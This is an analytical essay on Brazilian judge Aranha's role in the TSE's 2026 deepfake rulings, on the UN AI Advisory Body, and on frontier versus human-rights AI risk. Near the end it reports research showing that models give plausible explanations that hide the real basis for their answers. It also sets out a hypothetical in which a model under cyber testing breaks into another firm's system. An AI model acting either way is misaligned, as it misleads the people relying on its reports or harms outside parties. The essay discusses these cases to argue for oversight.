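The court had to settle that question in a case about the PL's national convention in July, where the party made Flávio Bolsonaro its candidate. Jair Bolsonaro could not attend because he was serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt, so the party showed an AI-generated version of him. TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) reported that the simulated former president called himself "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked supporters to welcome his son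 with open arms. The party streamed the convention on YouTube. A federation of the PT and two allied parties asked the TSE to fine Flávio Bolsonaro and take the video down, arguing that it was a deepfake and illegal early campaigning.

In an earlier ruling, on 8 May, the TSE (2026) unanimously rejected an appeal by Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, in a case about altered images and voices. It treated the ban as objective, so content could breach it without proof that it could mislead. By mid-August the justices disagreed about this strict reading. Fuzeira (2026), in *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes*, reported that some wanted the ban to cover even isolated edits of image and sound, partly to avoid a flood of lawsuits. Others reportedly disagreed about penalties, and at least one preferred simple fines.

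Mendonça proposed a narrower test on 25 August, while ordering the removal of a different video, which Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign had called false. The test, as quoted in IstoÉ's *Mendonça propõe tese sobre “deep fake” em eleições* (2026), would count synthetic audio or video as a deepfake only if it was realistic enough to create a false impression of authenticity about someone's words or actions, or about an event. The judge would assess this objectively, so a complainant would not have to find voters who had believed the video.

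It is sensible to limit the deepfake ban to realistic content, since it could otherwise cover an animated caricature that nobody would mistake for a recording. The limit also helps make sense of the block on AI content around the vote. That block prohibits AI content showing candidates "even if labelled", which implies that some of this content is lawful at other times. If every synthetic voice or moving image of a candidate were already an illegal deepfake, the block would add little except for still pictures.

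But the test depends on deception, and a synthetic endorsement can influence people who know it is synthetic. Supporters at the convention presumably knew that Jair Bolsonaro was in prison. His voice and face could still move them, and the party could choose exactly what he appeared to say. The 2024 ban applied even when the person shown had consented, so it was evidently meant to do more than protect that person from impersonation.

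The court decided the case on 1 September. It defined a deepfake as synthetic content that is realistic enough to confuse a voter and that creates or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. Stylised avatars, unrealistic drawings and technical improvements to sound or pictures fall outside the definition, according to Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026). The justices also held, by five votes to two, that the ban applies only to electoral propaganda. They then voted four to three against punishing Flávio Bolsonaro.

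Nunes Marques, by then the court's president, wrote for the majority. He argued that the video addressed party members and did not explicitly ask for votes, and that streaming the event did not automatically make it propaganda. Abrão (2026) reported in *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* that Nunes Marques saw no attempt to get around election law. Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira agreed with him.

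Aranha voted with the minority on the outcome, alongside Azevedo Marques and Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who had chaired the Commission of Jurists when she was a member. According to Terra, all three reasoned that even if the video was lawful within the convention, it ceased to be lawful when the party showed it live on social media. Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) names Cueva and Azevedo Marques, but not Aranha, as the two justices who wanted to extend the ban beyond propaganda. She apparently held that the ban covers only propaganda, but that the public broadcast made this video propaganda.

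The 2026 resolution gives some support to each side. It lets parties stream political events on their own channels before the campaign, which fits the majority's view that streaming alone changes nothing. It also requires propaganda within a party that appears on the internet to follow the rules for online campaigning, where applicable. Aranha has the better practical argument. People watching on YouTube were not necessarily party members, and a party could otherwise show the whole country a realistic deepfake by scheduling it for its convention. The majority left some room to prevent this, since judges must still consider the content, language, audience and context of each event.

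Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the decision might affect more than 50 cases, some of them about simulated endorsements and invented opinion polls.

### Accusations of partisanship

Before the judgment, *TSE flutua entre divergências internas sobre o uso da IA nas campanhas* (Lima, 2026) described the court as split mainly by who had appointed the justices, and placed Toffoli with Lula's appointees. Toffoli then voted with Nunes Marques and Mendonça, both appointed by Jair Bolsonaro to the Supreme Federal Court. Aranha's record is also mixed, since she voted against Flávio Bolsonaro in the convention case but had voted two weeks earlier to remove a PT deputy's video attacking him.

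The accusation intensified on 2 October, two days before the first round, over a ruling unrelated to AI. Aranha had barred the broadcaster Globo from showing an empty podium in its presidential debate. Veja's *Ministra do TSE que proibiu púlpito vazio na Globo atuou com Dino* (2026) said her injunction was one of those that influenced the debate's cancellation, and recalled her work for Lula's government. IstoÉ's *Ministra do TSE que decidiu sobre debate declarou voto em Lula* (2026) reported renewed attention to her public support for Lula in 2022. Amantéa's profile of her in the newspaper Gazeta do Povo the same day also highlighted her connection with Dino.

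These facts weaken public confidence in a judge who decides what the president's opponents may publish. A regulator of political speech needs that confidence more than most, because the losing side will often suspect censorship. But the facts do not show that she misread the deepfake rules, and Cueva, who had not worked for Lula's government, reached the same result.

On 26 November, Aranha told the court that she had received misogynistic abuse and threats because of her votes during the election, and that people had leaked her personal data and published her mother's address. Abrão (2026), in *Ministra do TSE expõe ataques e cobra apoio dos colegas*, reported that the court gave her security after death threats but, according to Aranha, had not investigated the attacks as political violence against women. Nunes Marques replied that he had acted on everything reported to him and had not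 known the details. Mendonça said he had expressed his sympathy during a phone call of almost an hour. Aranha told Nunes Marques that she had raised the attacks with him and in open court, and she offered to file a formal complaint.

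## The UN advisory body, the Global South and frontier risk

Before she became a judge, Aranha sat on the UN Advisory Body, which Secretary-General António Guterres convened for 12 months from 26 October 2023 to study how countries might govern AI together. The body could only make recommendations, whereas the TSE can order someone to take down a post within 24 hours.

### How the body worked

The UN chose the body's 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Members served in a personal capacity, so Aranha did not represent the Brazilian government, although she worked for it at the time. They delivered an interim report in under two months, spent five months consulting more than 2,000 people, and wrote the final report in under three months.

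The UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) records a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point in it. It is therefore weak evidence of Aranha's views on any particular proposal.

Aranha spoke briefly about the body at the two Senate hearings. On the day of its launch, she told senators that it would work on rules for global governance and might even lead to a global governing body (Senado Federal, 2023). In December 2024, she said its members, who included an anthropologist and a representative of the Vatican, had discussed ethics at length and debated which of AI's effects on society was the most important. She told the senators that her own answer was the shift from causation to correlation.

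### The seven recommendations

| Recommendation | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts would publish a yearly report on AI's abilities and risks, quarterly digests on its uses for development, and extra reports when new risks appeared |
| Policy dialogue | Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year to compare rules, discuss the panel's findings and voluntarily share serious incidents |
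| Standards exchange | Standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a register of definitions and tests for AI systems, and look for gaps |
| Capacity development network | Linked centres would train public officials and offer expertise, computing power and data to local researchers and social entrepreneurs |
| Global fund | Public and private donors would provide money, computing power, data and models for countries that cannot obtain them otherwise |
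| Data framework | Countries would develop common standards for the origin and use of training data, along with model contracts and trusts that manage data on other people's behalf |
| AI office | A small staff in the UN Secretariat would support the other six projects and advise the Secretary-General |

The members used the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one model for the scientific panel. They wanted the standards exchange because terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" have no agreed definition, so two systems can each pass a fairness test even though the tests have quite different requirements.

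The fund was a response to the unequal distribution of computing power. None of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. The members admitted that this was a rough indicator, since most such clusters lack graphics processors and so are of little use for advanced AI. They did not promise poorer countries the most advanced equipment, which even rich countries struggled to get.

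They also wrote that human rights must be at the centre of AI governance. But none of the seven recommendations would give individuals an enforceable claim, and the data framework would expressly not create new rights over data. Ana, the borrower refused a loan in the earlier example, could not take her case to any of these bodies. The training network might help her indirectly if it taught Brazilian officials how to examine a bank's software.

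The members considered an international AI agency but decided against recommending one for now. Such an agency would need a treaty before it could monitor or enforce rules, and the consultations had not produced a convincing case for giving an institution those powers.

### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly settled the details in an August 2025 resolution. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years and publish an annual report. They may summarise evidence but not prescribe policy, and they cover only non-military AI.

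The General Assembly appointed the panel's experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. American opposition is a serious handicap because many of the leading developers are American and the panel has no power to make them hand over information about their models.

Governments launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in September 2025. They planned sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, half as often as the Advisory Body had proposed. The UN opened an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in January 2025, with a wider remit than the AI office the report had proposed. Progress on the fund was slower, and in February 2026 Guterres was still asking for contributions towards a target of US$3 billion.

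Data Privacy Brasil held a session on these processes in Geneva on 9 July 2026. The organisers said in the announcement, ITU's *How can we articulate Global AI Governance with Human Rights* (2026), that global governance had given too little attention to digital harms, inclusion and human rights. An organisation that campaigns on these subjects will tend to find them neglected, but the criticism fits the institutions that governments chose to build first, which collect evidence and hold discussions but have no power to hear complaints.

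### The countries left out

The Advisory Body looked at which countries had joined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD and the G20 and the declarations from the first two AI safety summits. It found that 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All 29 countries in the Western group had joined at least one.

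Only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. These countries are the G7, and one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so this figure means less than it seems to. The figure of 118 does not have this problem, but it counts signatures, and a government can sign a declaration without having had much say in it.

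Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the body, said in UN News' *The UN's role in setting international rules on AI* that the UN should be involved partly because earlier discussions had taken place only within a few companies and governments, all in the Global North (roughly, the rich industrial countries). Brazil belongs to the G20 and signed the declaration of the first safety summit, so it is not one of the 118 countries, but like most of the Global South it mainly uses AI built by foreign companies.

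Some Brazilians answer this dependence with digital sovereignty, a country's ability to understand, develop and regulate the technology it relies on. In *Soberania digital e inteligência artificial no Brasil*, Belli, Medon and colleagues (2025) look for a basis for it in the Brazilian constitution and equate sovereignty in AI with sovereignty over data. Renata Mielli, coordinator of Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, argued for digital sovereignty at the December 2024 hearing, telling the senators that countries of the Global South were consumers of models trained elsewhere, mostly on English text. When somebody asked an image generator for a man from each Brazilian state, it produced stereotypes whose features often resembled those of people from the Global North. Mielli wanted Brazil to invest in infrastructure so that it could have AI that reflected its diversity.

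Aranha spoke next. Her December speech was about the power of companies over societies, including over American farmers, and mentioned neither the Global South nor sovereignty. A year earlier, just back from the meeting in Chile, she had said that all countries wanted international standards.

This problem is separate from foreign dependence. A Brazilian bank could train its own model on servers in São Paulo and still refuse Ana because of her postcode, while a right to human review would protect her even if the bank used an American model. But foreign dependence can make such rights harder to enforce, because a regulator that cannot inspect a foreign system, or lacks staff who understand it, will struggle to find out why it refused her.

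### Who decides what AI is for

Aranha began that speech by attacking technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own path and society can only adapt. According to the transcript from Senado Federal (2024), she told the senators that economic and social forces shape AI, and that the institutions behind it choose its direction. She thought recent AI contained little new science. Companies had combined enormous amounts of computing power and data with algorithms not much more sophisticated than before. Only a few large firms could do this, and they had collected much of the data from users of their social networks.

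She understated the science behind language models. Most of them use the transformer, a real advance that researchers at Google published in 2017. But anyone could then use the idea, and who could build the largest models came to depend heavily on money, data and computing power. This supports her point about concentration.

As an example of lock-in, she described lawsuits involving American farmers who wanted to change their AI supplier but could not, because the supplier kept their farm data in a closed store. She added that no legislation dealt with interoperability, which would let people use their data with a competing service.

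That was too sweeping. The LGPD already gave Brazilians the right to move their personal data to another provider, though the details depended on ANPD regulation. Since 2021, Brazil's Open Finance system has let bank customers share their account and credit history with competing lenders. The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, covers data from connected machines such as tractors, which privacy laws often miss because the data may concern a field rather than a person. These measures strengthen her case in one respect, because they show that legislators can open up closed stores of data if they want to.

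She then argued that a device can have consequences before anyone uses it for its stated purpose. Her wording is very close to *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the American political theorist Langdon Winner. One of Winner's examples was a mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California, that was so expensive it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The machine's size and price were enough to cause this, even if nobody intended it.

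Early choices are also hard to reverse, because people invest in them and form habits around them. Aranha thought this had happened with social networks, which now seemed almost impossible to change, and with the "sharing economy", which she said had turned out to involve no sharing. Companies had first defended themselves by appealing to freedom of expression, and were now warning that liability would stop technological progress. She wanted democratic oversight before AI became just as hard to change. She dismissed the idea that Brazil simply had to hurry, asking, "But what is AI for? Why do we want it?"

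Her question is harder to answer for a language model than for a tomato harvester. The same model can translate a contract, write a computer program or help a student with chemistry, and its developer does not know most of its eventual uses. A parliament cannot settle in advance what such a system is for, but it can decide what a school, a court or a welfare office may use it for, and public bodies can refuse to buy systems that restrict access to their own data. On this reading, her proposal is practical and does not require Brazil to control how foreign companies develop their models.

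The Advisory Body's members similarly thought that AI might end up either as ever larger models from ever fewer companies or as many small and medium-sized models that work together, and they wanted to make the second outcome more likely. Since then, Chinese companies have released strong models that anyone can download. A Brazilian firm can run one on its own computers without sending data to Silicon Valley, but it still depends on a foreign company to release the next one.

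### Frontier risk and human rights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. In October 2023, a few days before the British government held the first AI safety summit, Aranha told the senators that such models could endanger public safety and national defence. She called these risks "more serious" and distinguished them from risks to human rights. She said both needed regulation, then spent the rest of her speech on human rights.

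Aranha gave most of her attention to risks she had described as less serious than catastrophe, such as discrimination, which is reasonable for somebody drafting a Brazilian law. Brazil has little influence over how an American or Chinese company trains a frontier model, but it decides how banks, employers and the police use AI on its territory. These harms are also easier to study. A regulator can count refused loans and check whether a new rule has changed the pattern, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the next one. People who have already been harmed, such as somebody who has lost an income because of a false record, also need help now.

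The argument for putting frontier risk first is that some harms cannot be corrected. A right to contest a decision is useful only if the person is alive and the courts are working. Prevention can also be very valuable when disaster is unlikely. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that would kill a million people from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. It saves 1,000 lives a year on average, but in almost every year nobody could identify anyone it had saved. Politicians therefore have little reason to pay for it, and the future victims cannot organise because they do not know who they are. The argument's weakness is that nobody knows the real probabilities, and a large enough imagined disaster can seem to justify almost any policy.

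Brazil can pursue both aims. Safety tests before release and a duty to report incidents can protect a borrower as well as the public. The aims conflict mainly because both require money, expert staff and legislators' time.

The United Nations report covers both kinds of risk but leans towards Aranha's emphasis. The advisory body wrote that it did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, and concentrated on the near term. It organised risks by who is vulnerable, considering "who" is at risk and "where" before "what" the risk is. This makes it easier to see that a system may harm children or informal workers in particular, but it works less well for a danger that threatens everyone at once.

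The UN advisory body was firmer about weapons than about other extreme risks. It wrote that nobody should automate decisions to kill, and urged governments to complete a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. For other extreme risks, it left tougher institutions for later, to be considered if the dangers became more acute. Waiting is risky, because governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty and might not have that long.

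A poll of 348 AI experts from 68 countries, which the UN ran for the body in May 2024, helps explain the emphasis. The UN asked the experts how worried they were that various harms would become substantially worse within 18 months. Among them, 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information, 75% about states using AI in armed conflict, 74% about inequality from control over the technology and 67% about discrimination. Fewer than half were as worried about AI systems taking unintended actions on their own. The short period favoured harms that were already visible, so the poll is weak evidence of which risks are gravest in the long run.

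Procedural rights would do little against AI systems that take unintended actions. Suppose a developer is testing how well a model can break into computers, a configuration error leaves the test connected to the internet, and the model breaks into another firm's system. That firm has no decision to contest. The firm needed the developer to secure the test beforehand. Aranha's call for democratic oversight would still apply, because otherwise the developer whose model did the damage would also investigate the incident and judge how serious it was.

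### Her claims about what AI can do

Aranha made three remarks in December 2024 that bear on how seriously to take frontier risk. She said generative AI did not reason and merely put likely pieces of words next to one another, so it could not explain itself. She put its error rate at 30%. She also mentioned that people were saying the latest model had "hit a wall", but she made no such forecast herself.

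A language model writes roughly as described, by calculating probabilities for the next piece of text, picking one and repeating. This does not rule out reasoning, because a good prediction sometimes requires working out the answer. To predict the last line of a long multiplication reliably, a system has to do something equivalent to multiplying. OpenAI had already previewed o1, a model trained to work through problems in steps, in September 2024.

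Results from the following year show that she was wrong. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. The problems are new each year and require full written proofs, so a system that only placed familiar words side by side would have had almost no chance of solving them. The results also show that AI progress had not permanently stalled in 2024.

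Her point about explanations is stronger. A model can easily explain its answer, but the explanation may not give the real reason. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models sample questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions, and justified the choice with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern. A bank that asked a chatbot why it had refused Ana could get the same kind of answer. The right to an explanation therefore needs evidence about how the system behaves, such as tests of whether the result changes with the postcode.

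The 30% error rate means little unless the task is specified. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions that the company published in October 2024, but it made far fewer mistakes on easy questions. Aranha also argued that a system that was wrong about who wrote a samba would make mistakes everywhere, since it was the same technology. But a credit score usually comes from a different kind of model, trained and tested on repayment records, so its accuracy has to be measured separately.

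Most of her case for rights still holds after these corrections. If a system makes 10 million decisions a year and only 1% are wrong, 100,000 people still need a way to challenge them. Greater accuracy can make human review harder, because an employee who finds 99 correct files in a row may not read the hundredth carefully. Just after her speech, Aranha told the committee's chairman that correcting the errors would not be enough. She was also worried about surveillance and about systems built more for productivity or profit than for people's rights, and a model that reasons very well can be used for those purposes too.

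Her argument about concentration also does not depend on AI progress having stopped. If it had, smaller companies could have caught up, and the power of the largest would probably have declined. Continued progress that depends on expensive computing gives her more reason to worry.

Any suggestion that frontier risks can wait depends on her low estimate of AI. A text generator that cannot reason would be unlikely to threaten national defence, but a system that can break into other people's computers plausibly could. Her position in 2023, when she called frontier risks more serious and wanted rules for them, is easier to defend than her description of the technology a year later. Her warning of August 2026, reported by Meio News, concerned politics and voters and did not correct what she had told the Senate about reasoning or errors.
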